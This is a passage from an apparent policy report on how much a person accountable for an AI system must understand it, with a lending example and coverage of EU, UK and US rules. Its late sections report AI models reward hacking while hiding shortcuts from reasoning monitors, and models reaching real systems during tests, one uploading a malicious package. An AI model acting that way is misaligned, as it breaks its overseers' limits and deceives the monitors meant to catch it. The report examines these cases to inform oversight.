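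*Human oversight* (TechDispatch, 2025), a paper available from Spain's data-protection authority, calls for adequate training and enough time for each review. It also says organisations should ensure that oversight does not become a fallback for assigning responsibility when a system fails. This last concern is close to Elish's worry about moral crumple zones.

### The draft standard on oversight

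Vague terms such as "properly understand" would matter less if a technical standard explained how to meet them. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a set of AI standards. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By late October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management for providers, and were still developing the rest. Lawmakers cited the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

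The standard on human oversight is still a draft. Germany's standards institute published it in August 2026 as part 3 of *AI trustworthiness framework* (DIN, 2026) and took comments until 7 October. The draft covers three kinds of oversight: reviewing results afterwards, responding to alerts and monitoring continuously. According to DIN's list of its contents, it also covers testing for automation bias, training material for overseers and periodic review of who is assigned to oversight. The only listed heading about competency concerns the people who check biometric matches.

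Laux and Ruschemeier had proposed that the standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. They thought the "gold standard" might be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but doubted that lawmakers and standards bodies would want to impose the cost. The draft's section on testing suggests that the idea has made some progress. The lender could learn more from such a test than from a certificate of attendance, because the test would measure whether officers accept wrong scores.

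Compliance with a standard will be voluntary. But once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, regulators must presume that a system built to it meets the corresponding legal requirements unless they can prove otherwise, according to *General FAQ* (European Commission). This will benefit the vendor more than the lender. *AI trustworthiness framework* (BSI), from the UK's standards body, describes the oversight standard as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so the standard is unlikely to settle how much a buyer's overseers must know.

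The people who write these standards will therefore strongly influence what the law requires in practice, and Laux and Ruschemeier warn that industry interests may capture the process. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (November 2026), the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for more openness about how the standards bodies work.

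### Which position the law comes closest to

EU law is closest to the moderate position, that someone in the chain must understand the system, but not necessarily the owner. Articles 14 and 26 require a person who understands the system's limits and give that person the power to override or stop it, so triggers and records alone are not enough. The articles do not support the strict position, because they place no requirements on the accountable owner as such.

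The Act only partly fits the moderate position, in which the person who understands the model helps decide whether to keep it. The Act's overseers may have no say in that decision once they have dealt with the output in front of them, and Article 26 does not require the head of lending to consult them before she restarts a suspended model. For her own decision, the Act relies mainly on the vendor's instructions, logs and reports to the authorities, which is closer to process-based oversight.

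The duties also fall on companies, so a breach by the lender would not settle whether she deserves blame. Compliance also would not mean that she could decide well or explain her decision to the board. The lender could train its loan officers well and still have a head of lending who accepts a stability index as evidence about missed payments. It could reduce that risk by formally assigning her part of the oversight, such as the monthly review of defaults in each score band. From December 2027, Article 26(2) would then require her to have the competence and training for that task.

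## How much must a senior manager in finance understand?

The AI Act leaves part of a bank's internal governance to financial law. The UK is outside the EU, but its financial regulators' rules are the most developed test of whether someone can be accountable for a system she did not build. The regulators can fine a named manager for a failure in her part of the business, so managers have a strong personal interest in knowing how much they must understand.

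### How the Senior Managers Regime works

Parliament created the Senior Managers Regime after the 2008 financial crisis, and it now covers most regulated financial firms. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report on AI commissioned by the board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), outlines how the regime works. Firms divide responsibility for key areas among their senior managers and apply to the FCA to approve each manager. A Statement of Responsibilities records what each manager answers for. Managers must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches of the rules in their areas.

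Suppose the lender is British, and its head of lending is an approved senior manager whose statement covers consumer loans. She answers for the credit model because the loans depend on it, even if the statement never mentions AI. According to *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI*, an article by the law firm Foot Anstey, the FCA has consulted on making responsibility for AI more explicit. It could require firms to give a senior manager specific responsibility for AI or to add AI to existing managers' statements, or it could issue guidance on what reasonable steps mean for AI.

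A dedicated AI manager would probably know more about models than the head of lending. But then one person would understand the scores while another decided whom to lend to, and each might assume the other was watching the defaults. Adding AI to the head of lending's statement of responsibilities would avoid this, but would not settle what she has to learn.

The regulators can punish her under a legal provision called the duty of responsibility. They must show that the firm broke a rule, that she was responsible for the relevant activity, and that she did not take the steps they could reasonably expect of a person in her position to prevent or stop the breach.

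The lender breaks no rule by losing money on the 500 extra defaults, but it must check that borrowers can afford to repay. Suppose the FCA finds that the lender broke this rule by relying on scores that didn't account for higher rents. It would then ask what the head of lending did when the monthly report showed the missed payments. The safest band has about 2,000 new loans a month, and 4% now default instead of 2%, so each month's lending adds about 40 unexpected defaults. She probably took reasonable steps if she demanded evidence from the vendor, ordered an independent test and had officers verify incomes in the meantime, even if some of those borrowers still defaulted, but probably not if she accepted the stability index as an answer and filed the report.

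The test depends on the senior manager's position, not her background. A head of lending who has never studied statistics must still do what the regulator could expect of anyone in her post. Expertise alone does not satisfy the test, as the fine on TSB's chief information officer showed.

The FCA's guidance on its conduct rules, which predates the current debate about AI, is more specific about understanding. Its examples of managers failing to inform themselves properly include letting transactions go ahead without sufficiently understanding the risks, accepting an implausible or unsatisfactory explanation from a subordinate without testing it, and failing to obtain an independent expert opinion where one is appropriate. The same reasoning applies to the vendor's answer about the stability index, even though a vendor is not a subordinate.

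Managers may also delegate, as long as they choose a suitable person and oversee them effectively. The head of lending can therefore leave the testing to a validator, but she has to read his report and follow up on what he found.

### The complaint that managers cannot show control

Firms told the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises financial regulation, that senior managers cannot produce evidence that they control opaque AI systems. Under the regime, a manager is supposed to be in charge of her area, but nobody at the firm can explain why some systems produce the outputs they do.

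The FCA answered that managers should understand what they knowingly deploy. *AI regulation in financial services turning principles into practice*, an article by the law firm BCLP, reports that Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, told the committee that the regulator did not intend to introduce "prescriptive AI rules". Her colleague David Geale stressed that explainability and governance were non-negotiable, particularly where a model's decisions affect consumers or the integrity of markets.

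The firms' complaint equates seeing inside a system with controlling it. The head of lending cannot see how the model weighs each input, but she can give the FCA evidence that she controls how the lender uses it: the limits she agreed, the monthly counts, the validator's tests and the rule that stops automatic approvals. The complaint is more convincing when an applicant asks why the lender refused her, because a record of good average performance does not explain a single decision. Geale's position implies that a lender in that situation should choose a model its staff can explain.

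The complaint also overstates what the law requires. An earlier version of the regime would have made managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but Parliament put the burden of proof on the regulator instead. In practice, a manager still needs records. The burden of proof will not help the head of lending much if the FCA has emails showing that the vendor's answer was evasive and she has nothing to show that she pursued it.

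The FCA's answer has weaknesses too. "Understand" could mean knowing what a system is for, how it fails or how it works, and these take very different amounts of study. "Knowingly" is also a problem. The vendor might add a language model to software the lender already uses, or loan officers might paste bank statements into a public chatbot. The head of lending would not have knowingly deployed AI in either case, but the FCA could still ask why she had no way of finding out, much as philosophers ask whether a person's ignorance is her own fault.

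Many firms would have struggled to meet a demanding reading of "understand". Latham & Watkins' *Regulators Publish Third UK Financial Services Artificial Intelligence Survey* summarises a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in November 2024. Most firms were using AI, but many only partly understood how it worked. This is more worrying for managers because the finding is about whole firms. A manager who does not understand a model can normally ask a colleague who does, but not if nobody at the firm understands it.

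In January 2026, the committee recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year, according to a Latham & Watkins analysis in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long term impact of AI*, a submission from an industry body, asks for "targeted clarity" on how the regime applies to specific uses of AI, particularly where complex supply chains include technology companies that the FCA does not regulate. Some member firms wanted non-binding illustrative scenarios, while others wanted clarification only for clearly defined problems backed by evidence.

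Both groups had a point. A scenario about a vendor's credit model would give the head of lending something to compare her own conduct with. But Power's criticism of auditing also applies to guidance, because a firm's lawyers could turn the same scenario into a form that managers would complete instead of thinking about their own model.

### What the Mills Review found

The FCA launched the Mills Review in January 2026 and published it on 6 July. Sheldon Mills and his team drew on 140 written submissions and meetings with firms, academics, consumer groups and other regulators. Mills concludes that the Senior Managers Regime is sound. None of the firms argued for changing its model of accountability, but many were working out how to keep complying as they automated more.

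His answer depends on how much work people hand over to the AI system. He describes five stages and names most of them after the human's role.

| Stage | Division of work | Example at the lender | How well the regime works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | A person uses AI as a tool | An analyst has a language model tidy up a report | Effectively |
| Collaborator | A person and the AI system plan and act together | An officer and a language model work through a complicated file | Effectively |
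| Consultant | The AI system recommends and a person decides | An officer sees the score and decides on the loan | Effectively, but people may need to challenge the output |
| Approver | The AI system prepares an action and a person authorises it | An agent completes the application and an officer signs it | Accountability is clear, but oversight is harder |
| Observer | The AI system acts within set limits and a person monitors it | Software approves anyone in the safest band on the score alone | Accountability is clear but harder to exercise, and meaningful control is hard to evidence |

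Mills expects problems in the last two stages. He warns that without guidance, opaque systems and drift could leave the regulator unable to identify who was in fact responsible for an outcome, and leave the people who are responsible on paper unable to exercise meaningful control. It is hard to blame anyone fairly without knowing who was responsible. A manager who lacks meaningful control will also find it hard to decide well, and training will not help her if the system acts before she can intervene.

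He also gives two reasons why the problem may shrink. Future models may be less opaque, and better assurance tools, including checks before and after a firm starts using a model, could make it easier for managers to take reasonable steps, even with models that other companies supply. Both are possible, but a manager who has to sign off a system this year can rely only on current tools.

Another argument for keeping the regime as it is concerns firms in a technological race, which might treat fines as a cost of doing business. Mills thinks personal accountability could restrain such firms because their managers answer as individuals. That accountability gives the head of lending a reason to be careful, but it does not make her any better at recognising a faulty model.

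The table may be too optimistic about the consultant stage. The regime works at that stage only if people challenge what the system recommends, and in the experiments on automation bias, trained and experienced people often failed to do so. Mills's ratings are his team's judgement, informed by submissions from firms that mostly wanted to keep the regime, rather than the result of a study of how well staff challenge AI output.

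A firm can also move from one stage to another without deciding to. On paper, the lender's officers are at the consultant stage because they use the score as advice. If they have six minutes per file and agree with nearly every score, they are closer to approvers. For any applicant in the safest band whom the software approves automatically, the lender is already at the observer stage, even though it uses the same model. To know how much oversight her model needs, the head of lending therefore has to find out what her staff do with the scores, which takes no technical knowledge.

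The chapter on the regime sets no level of technical understanding for managers. Mills focuses more on evidence, and recommends that the FCA clarify how senior managers can demonstrate reasonable steps when decisions are spread across several systems. He also wants firms to continue testing after deployment and to have controls that detect when a system moves outside its expected bounds. Validating a model only once does not always deal well with drift, biased data or a language model's false statements. These recommendations are closest to process-based oversight, although someone has to know what the bounds should be.

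Managers remain accountable even for parts of a model's behaviour they cannot directly control. In Mills's example, a loan or a piece of financial advice may depend on several connected AI systems, some at the firm and some at other companies. This makes errors harder to trace. For the lender, a wrong refusal could start with the language model that read the bank statements, the credit model that used the income figure, or the officer who accepted the result. The head of lending would need records from all three to explain the refusal.

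Mills also recommends that the FCA develop its own ability to assess AI models, because it may otherwise have to rely on what firms and vendors tell it. In Bovens's terms, the FCA is the forum, and if it cannot judge a manager's explanation, it will tend to judge the paperwork instead. Suppose two managers each submit 300 pages of test results, but only one manager's tests cover self-employed borrowers. An inspector who does not know why this matters might conclude that both managers had taken reasonable steps.

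The review made recommendations for the FCA's board and executives to consider, and did not itself change any rules. In its summary, *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the law firm A&O Shearman tells clients that the regime will stay as it is and that they can expect clarification on how it applies to autonomous AI.

### The FCA's guidance of October and November 2026

The first clarification, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), came on 19 October. It gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from the regulator's supervision of firms, its contact with the industry and the schemes in which it lets firms test AI systems. According to LawFuel's summary, the guidance covers the treatment of customers, especially vulnerable ones; governance and accountability; and operational resilience, meaning a firm's ability to keep its services running. It is meant to help firms apply the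 existing rules, so the test for a senior manager is still whether she took reasonable steps.

Wraight (2026), in *Data Quality for AI Governance*, reports that the FCA found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring, and that firms' governance was lagging behind their use of AI. The unclear accountability is striking because the industry has to write down who is responsible for what. A statement that makes one manager responsible for lending and another for technology may have been clear until the lender bought a model that falls under both roles.

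David Rundle, a partner at BCLP, thinks the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects and that the use of AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). Lawyers who advise worried managers may prefer precise rules, but his objection is serious. It is easy to see that a manager who never asked about the model has failed and that one who commissioned three independent tests has not. The head of lending is more likely to be in between, with one validation report that she mostly understood and a vendor who answered most of her questions.

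One reason for the FCA to leave the standard open is that a lender with one bought-in credit model needs different things from its managers than a bank with 400 models of its own. Mills likewise wants expectations to be proportionate to a system's autonomy and risk. Another reason is that managers could easily meet a precise standard without gaining the understanding it was meant to ensure. If the FCA required 20 hours of training, managers would attend, but the trial with doctors in Pakistan suggests that many would still accept wrong answers afterwards.

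But an open standard leaves managers unsure what it requires until the regulator acts against one of them. Until then, cautious managers may refuse to use a model that would treat applicants more fairly than the old scorecard, and less cautious ones may assume that they have done enough. The FCA could reduce this uncertainty without writing a rule by publishing borderline cases. For instance, it could describe a manager who asked the vendor a sensible question, received an incomplete answer and kept the model running for a month while she sought a full one, and then explain whether that was reasonable.

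On 24 November, the FCA published a second text, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that plan to offer AI agents in finance. The regulator reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). A manager therefore cannot defend herself by arguing that an AI agent made the decision.

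According to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, the FCA is mainly concerned about agents that go beyond giving information and move money, arrange borrowing or make investments at speed and scale. Firms have to identify which of these activities need FCA authorisation. Some products may need it at launch, and others later as they develop.

If the lender's agent now collects missing documents but an update would let it arrange loans with other companies, the head of lending has to notice that the lender's legal position may have changed. She needs an accurate list of what the agent can do, and someone who will tell her when the list changes. The reminder about senior managers establishes who answers for the agent, but it doesn't specify how well she has to understand it.

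### Uses and risks, or how the model works?

Many directors would say they need to know what their firm uses AI for and what could go wrong, but not how the models work. Their reasoning is much the same as the case for process, and their time is also limited. A director who spent a month learning how credit models weigh their inputs would have less time to ask whether the bank should lend to people who are already in debt.

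Other lawyers expect more. According to WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), written before the October guidance, the FCA treats data quality as a core conduct risk and not merely a technical issue. On this reading, firms should understand where their training data came from, what its limitations are and how it drifts. WilmerHale sees a risk of enforcement when decision-makers do not understand the limitations of the data behind a model.

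WilmerHale's list is close to the strict position, since it includes training data and drift. But most of it concerns what the firm should understand, and a firm can meet that standard if its validator has that understanding. Only the warning about decision-makers applies to individuals, and the head of lending would satisfy it if she knew about the gap in the data on self-employed borrowers. The list is also a law firm's interpretation of the regulator's views, and lawyers have good reason to warn clients early.

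The two views differ less than they seem to, because drift, poor training data and failure modes are all risks. A director who knew what could go wrong with the credit model would know about rising rents and the lack of self-employed borrowers in its training data. The practical view fails only when "risks" means no more than a line in a risk register, such as "model may be inaccurate", which is true of any model and gives nobody a reason to act.

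Both views leave out what managers need to know about the evidence on a model, such as what a stability index can and cannot detect. They need that knowledge to meet the FCA's older guidance, which criticises managers who accept unsatisfactory explanations.

Ropes & Gray, a law firm that wrote about the FCA's request for views on good AI practice in May 2026, advises firms to be able to show how their governance works in practice. If the head of lending tells the FCA that she reviews a dashboard every month, the regulator may then ask what she would expect to see on it if the model were failing. A manager who has learned only a list of uses and risks may be unable to answer.

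Foot Anstey expects any guidance to stress adequate skills and experience "within the firm and senior team", which would let managers share the knowledge. The lender's chief risk officer might understand the validation reports better than the head of lending, and could question the vendor with her. But the duty of responsibility falls on individuals, so she would still have to show that asking him was a reasonable step and that she acted on his answer.

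### The American comparison

US bank regulators start from the model and ask who is qualified to challenge it. From April 2011, their main guidance was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter that relied on "effective challenge" of models by informed, independent people. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with revised guidance, SR 26-2.

The Federal Reserve kept the idea of effective challenge and now describes the people who carry it out as "objective experts". It judges validation by the rigour of the review, not by where the reviewers sit in the organisation, so the lender could not defend a weak test by saying a separate department had done it.

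The new guidance covers boards and senior management in less detail than the old letter did. Its short section on roles recommends that banks specify which individuals are responsible for developing, validating and monitoring each model, and watch for conflicts of interest between those roles. It does not list what a director or senior manager should know.

The guidance treats people like the head of lending mainly as model users and business managers. It notes that managers whose business a model affects may question its methods and assumptions, particularly when the results are unexpected. It also says that using a model effectively depends on clearly understanding its limitations. This is much the same as recognising a warning and questioning the answer, while experts diagnose the problem.

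She would need to understand more in one exceptional case, when the bank urgently needs to use a model before anyone has finished validating it. The agencies then recommend paying more attention to the model's limitations, telling the people affected about them, and restricting or closely monitoring its use. Without a validation report, whoever approves the model has to rely more on her own understanding, probably while under pressure to approve it.

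| | UK Senior Managers Regime | US guidance, SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | A named senior manager for each key area | The bank, which should define individual roles |
| Who needs expertise | Not specified, but managers must take reasonable steps | Those who validate and challenge models |
| What happens after a failure | Regulators can punish the manager if the firm broke a rule and she did not take reasonable steps | No criticism for departing from the guidance itself, but possible action over legal violations or unsafe practices |
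| Generative AI and agents | Covered, since the regime applies whatever technology a firm uses | Excluded |

The British regime identifies the person who will have to explain herself but leaves her to work out what she should have known. The American guidance describes the knowledge needed to challenge a model well, but does not hold a named senior person responsible if nobody does so. A lender could combine the two by making the head of lending personally responsible for ensuring that someone with the expertise and standing described in SR 26-2 has challenged the model. She would need to know enough to tell whether the challenge had really taken place.

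Even if this lender were a US bank, the American guidance would only be an example for it to follow. The agencies consider the guidance most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank with 100,000 personal loans would need an average loan of $300,000 to reach that size. The guidance may still be relevant to smaller banks that depend heavily on complex models.

The agencies call generative AI and AI agents "novel and rapidly evolving", and leave banks to choose suitable controls for them through their own risk management. The language model that reads bank statements would therefore fall outside the guidance. But its income figures are inputs to the credit model, and the guidance treats poor inputs as a source of model risk, so a validator who followed it carefully would have to check those figures. A head of lending who knew only that the language model was out of scope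 might never ask for this check.

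## Can the person in charge keep up as systems change and act on their own?

Regulators expect managers to keep understanding the systems they are accountable for. The lender could teach its head of lending what she needs to know this year, but people lose skills they no longer practise, and vendors may replace a system before anyone has finished studying it. An AI agent may also cause harm throughout a weekend before she sees a report.

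### When the system takes over the practice

*The oversight paradox*, an article on the World Economic Forum's website, sets out the deskilling argument. People keep the skill they need to oversee work by doing that work, but the AI system now does it for them. The article raises the question of when a lawyer who has spent two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts, and writing none, would lose the ability to notice what a contract has left out. The problem grows as the system improves, because people hand over more of the work and the remaining errors are harder to spot.

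The article also argues that each improvement in AI raises the level an overseer has to reach. On GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, human experts score about 65%. The best AI score was 39% when the test came out in late 2023 and about 94% by 2026.

At the lender, this matters first for the loan officers, who used to judge applications by hand and now start from a score. It also affects the head of lending, because she relies on the officers to take over if she switches the model off. *Keeping an Eye on AI* treats handing decisions back to people in this way as the least demanding form of effective oversight, but even that requires officers who can still judge a loan without the score.

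Evidence from real workplaces is scarce. The most cited study in this debate, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The study examined records from four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection system in late 2021. From then on, the appointment date determined whether the system was on. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

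| | Three months before AI | Three months after, AI off | Three months after, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Share that found at least one adenoma or cancer | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), with declines at all four centres. Even with the system on, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before the centres introduced it, although that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment.

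The study's design doesn't rule out other explanations. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of the looking. The later patients were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower. The rate fell most at the two centres where it had started highest, as one would expect if those centres had earlier had an unusually good few months. Doctors also found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination as before.

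Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill built over 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to the system become less motivated and focused without it. That would be a lapse of attention, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but a missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient in either case.

Specialists disagree about how to interpret the result. A commentary quoted by Scimex, a science news service, calls it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, advises caution about concluding that AI alone was the cause. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes the findings of a different colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, as reassuring. Budzyń and colleagues later called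 their own work hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to find out whether the effect is real. The lender should treat the result as a reason to test its own officers, not as an estimate of how much skill they will lose.

In one of the letters to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose how to do that. They prefer the term "skill reallocation", because people who practise one part of a job less can give more attention to the rest. They consider this unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the skills it needs when the system is off or wrong. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular work with the system off. The lender could hide the score on one application in 20 until the officer has made a decision. This would keep the officers in practice and show the head of lending whether they could manage without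 the model.

A further test in the World Economic Forum article is whether the overseer "could still do the job without the AI". This is a reasonable test for a loan officer but a poor one for an accountable owner. The head of lending's own job is to read figures and question the people who produce them, and the credit model does not do this work for her. She would lose practice only if she also delegated that work, for instance by having a language model summarise the monthly report and draft her questions to the vendor.

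Her successor may have a bigger problem, because in ten years the lender may have to promote someone who has never judged a loan without a score. The Polish study covered only experienced doctors, so it offers no evidence about people who never learned the skill.

### A falling figure that hid a growing problem

An owner who stays in practice can still misread a dashboard if she doesn't know how the system produced the numbers. Google published a good example in October 2026.

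Developers train language models partly by rewarding them for completed tasks. A model can sometimes earn the reward through a shortcut, such as changing a test so that faulty software passes. Developers call this reward hacking. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search that text for signs of shortcuts.

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong.

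| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| How often hacking-related terms appeared in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

While a penalty for shortcuts was in force, the model probably took more of them and mentioned fewer. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, so an untrained reader whose dashboard showed only the top row would naturally conclude that the penalty was working. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and left 112 of them unmentioned in its reasoning. If the 26% rise in suspicious features reflects an equal rise in shortcuts, it took 1,260 at the end and left about 459 unmentioned. Anyone who looked for shortcuts by reading the reasoning would have missed four times as many as before.

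Google also had evidence that the penalty caused the change. In a comparable run where the scoring process no longer had access to the model's reasoning, hacking-related language stayed about as common throughout.

If the lender cut a branch's bonus for every complaint it recorded, and recorded complaints fell by 61%, the head of lending would suspect that branches had stopped recording them. To reason the same way about the model, she needs to know that the figure and the penalty were both based on what the model wrote. A specialist could tell her this in a minute if she asked whether the figure measures what the system did or only what it wrote about it, much as she should ask whether the stability index includes missed payments.

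Her question would be useful only if someone had also examined the solutions. Google's specialists had, so they could tell that the fall was misleading. An owner whose vendor had measured only the reasoning could have learned at most that nobody knew whether the fall was misleading.

### What the experts missed

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, employs people with far more technical fluency than anyone could expect of a head of lending. Between July and September 2026, it disclosed four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model has to find information hidden on a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but it did, because the test environment, which an outside partner had built, was misconfigured. In the case that most concerned Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded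 a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it.

Specialists missed chances to prevent or discover these incidents. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration itself. Its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a January incident that the company identified only in August, in a separate set.

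Anthropic also had trouble checking the tasks it uses to train its models. By spring 2026, it was producing tasks faster than its systems could vet them, and human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed tasks as false alarms.

Anthropic's explanation changed too. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic now thinks it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models wrote. Some of its automated monitors had the same weakness. When Anthropic tested them on the transcripts, those that read the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real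 was at stake.

Anyone who has to explain an AI failure quickly may give an honest answer that later changes. A board or regulator that questioned Anthropic in July would have received an answer that the company revised within weeks. If the lender's agent went wrong, the head of lending might have to report to the Financial Conduct Authority before anyone had finished investigating. She would be safer if she separated what her staff had checked from what the agent had recorded about its own actions.

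As at TSB, expertise did not prevent the failure, but specialists were needed to find the fourth case and correct the July explanation. Most of the evidence comes from the company's investigation of itself, although the company has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the test environments had been sealed off from the internet as intended. It now asks its partners to verify before every test that the environments are sealed off. An owner could have asked who had checked this, and when, without knowing how to seal them off.

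Asking while a test was running would have been harder, because each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours and no person took part between the model's steps. Similar conditions at a bank would belong to the observer stage in the Mills Review, where a system acts and a person only monitors it. Suppose the lender's agent processes 40 applications an hour from 6 p.m. on Friday until 8 a.m. on Monday, for a total of 2,480. If it sends the wrong documents in one case out of 50, about 50 customers' papers will have gone to strangers before the office opens.

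The head of lending cannot prevent this on the Sunday, however well she understands agents. She has to apply that understanding earlier, when she decides what the agent may do without approval and what must stop it automatically. Anthropic has added such a control to its own tests. If a model tries to escape the test environment, the control blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

### Relying on specialists and a fast halt

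OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, bases much of its approach on such procedures. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by the company's own staff, and release to the public. During research, the company keeps models in sealed environments. When staff start to use a model, the company tests its behavior and monitors it closely. After release, the company adds protections against misuse. A model has to pass a review before it moves to the next stage. A central system can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

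The company wants written safety cases to support such decisions. These are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks, already used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that developers of the most advanced models should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue a run of reinforcement learning, the reward-based training described above.

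Under this arrangement, the person who approves a model need not know everything about it. She can read the argument, ask what evidence supports each step and refuse to sign if a step has none. After every update, the lender's validator could write two pages explaining why the new version is safe to use and what result would prove him wrong.

But, as with the lender's thresholds, specialists still have to write the argument and decide what would justify a halt. Someone also has to notice the problem before anyone can order one. The January incident at Anthropic went unnoticed for about seven months, and a faster way to halt the system would have saved almost none of that time.

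Procedures go out of date as well. OpenAI says it is working towards safety cases, but acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. A safety case that held for one model may fail for the next, so somebody has to check whether its assumptions are still true.

### Does faster change make understanding more or less valuable?

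People can draw opposite conclusions from this. One is that the owner's understanding becomes more valuable as systems change faster. Triggers, test files and safety cases describe the system as it was when someone wrote them. After an update, the owner may have to decide before specialists have revised them, and she will decide better if she can tell which old assurances still apply. Anthropic's tests, for example, had never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world.

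The opposite conclusion is that no one's understanding lasts long enough to rely on. Roda reports in *When nobody checks the work* (November 2026) that AI tools can already generate or apply software changes faster than people can check or fully understand them. If specialists with access to the transcripts needed weeks to understand what their own models had done, a head of lending who took a course in January has little chance of understanding a model that arrives in June. She may even be worse off than a colleague who knows nothing, because she may trust what she learned about the old version.

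Both arguments are partly right, because they concern different kinds of knowledge.

| What the head of lending knows | Example | How long it is likely to last |
|---|---|---|
| Where this version fails | The scores are unreliable for self-employed applicants | Until the next update, or until the applicants change |
| How systems of this type fail | A model's written reasoning may not match what it does | Perhaps a few years |
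| How to question evidence | A figure may improve because people or systems have stopped recording the problem | Probably her whole career |

The obsolescence argument is convincing for the top row, so she needs a new briefing whenever the model changes. It is much weaker for the bottom row. A credit manager from the 1980s would have known to distrust a sudden fall in recorded arrears at a branch that earned a bonus for low arrears.

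Still, she needs more than good questions. Suppose she asks how the vendor knows that its agent behaved properly over the weekend, and the vendor replies that a monitor read all of the agent's reasoning and found nothing wrong. Even after ten years of questioning suppliers, she may not recognize that this is a weak answer. She would have to know that such reasoning can mislead a monitor. That belongs in the middle row, with the knowledge that needs updating every so often.

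She can also slow the change down. In April 2026, before it knew about any of the incidents, Anthropic froze all changes to its main set of training tasks for about a month so that staff could rebuild the way they checked them. They flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems and put those back only after fixing them. The lender cannot stop the vendor developing new versions, but its contract could require 30 days' notice of each one and allow the lender to stay on the old version until the validator has tested the new one. If the vendor refuses, the head of lending can give the model less to do. She could let the agent collect documents but not send any until someone has explained to her what has changed.

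## How could the knowledge be divided along the chain and tested?

When the vendor updates its agent, somebody has to explain the change to the head of lending. That person must know more about the agent than she does, and she must know enough to notice a poor explanation. The moderate position, that someone in the chain must be technically fluent but that person need not be the owner, works only if the lender decides who needs which knowledge and checks that they have it.

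### What each role needs to know

| Role | Needs to know | Can leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officers | How borrowers earn and repay, where the scores are unreliable, how to report a doubtful one | Why the model fails there |
| Analyst who runs the monitor | What each figure leaves out, and how much it varies by chance | Whether a risk is worth taking |
| Validator | How the model can fail, how to look for faults nobody has listed, enough about lending to follow the officers | How many extra defaults the lender can accept |
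| Head of lending | What the model predicts, its main failure modes, what the tests covered, what each available action would do | Diagnosis and repair |
| Board | How much risk the lender will take, and whether the head of lending's answers make sense | The details of each test |

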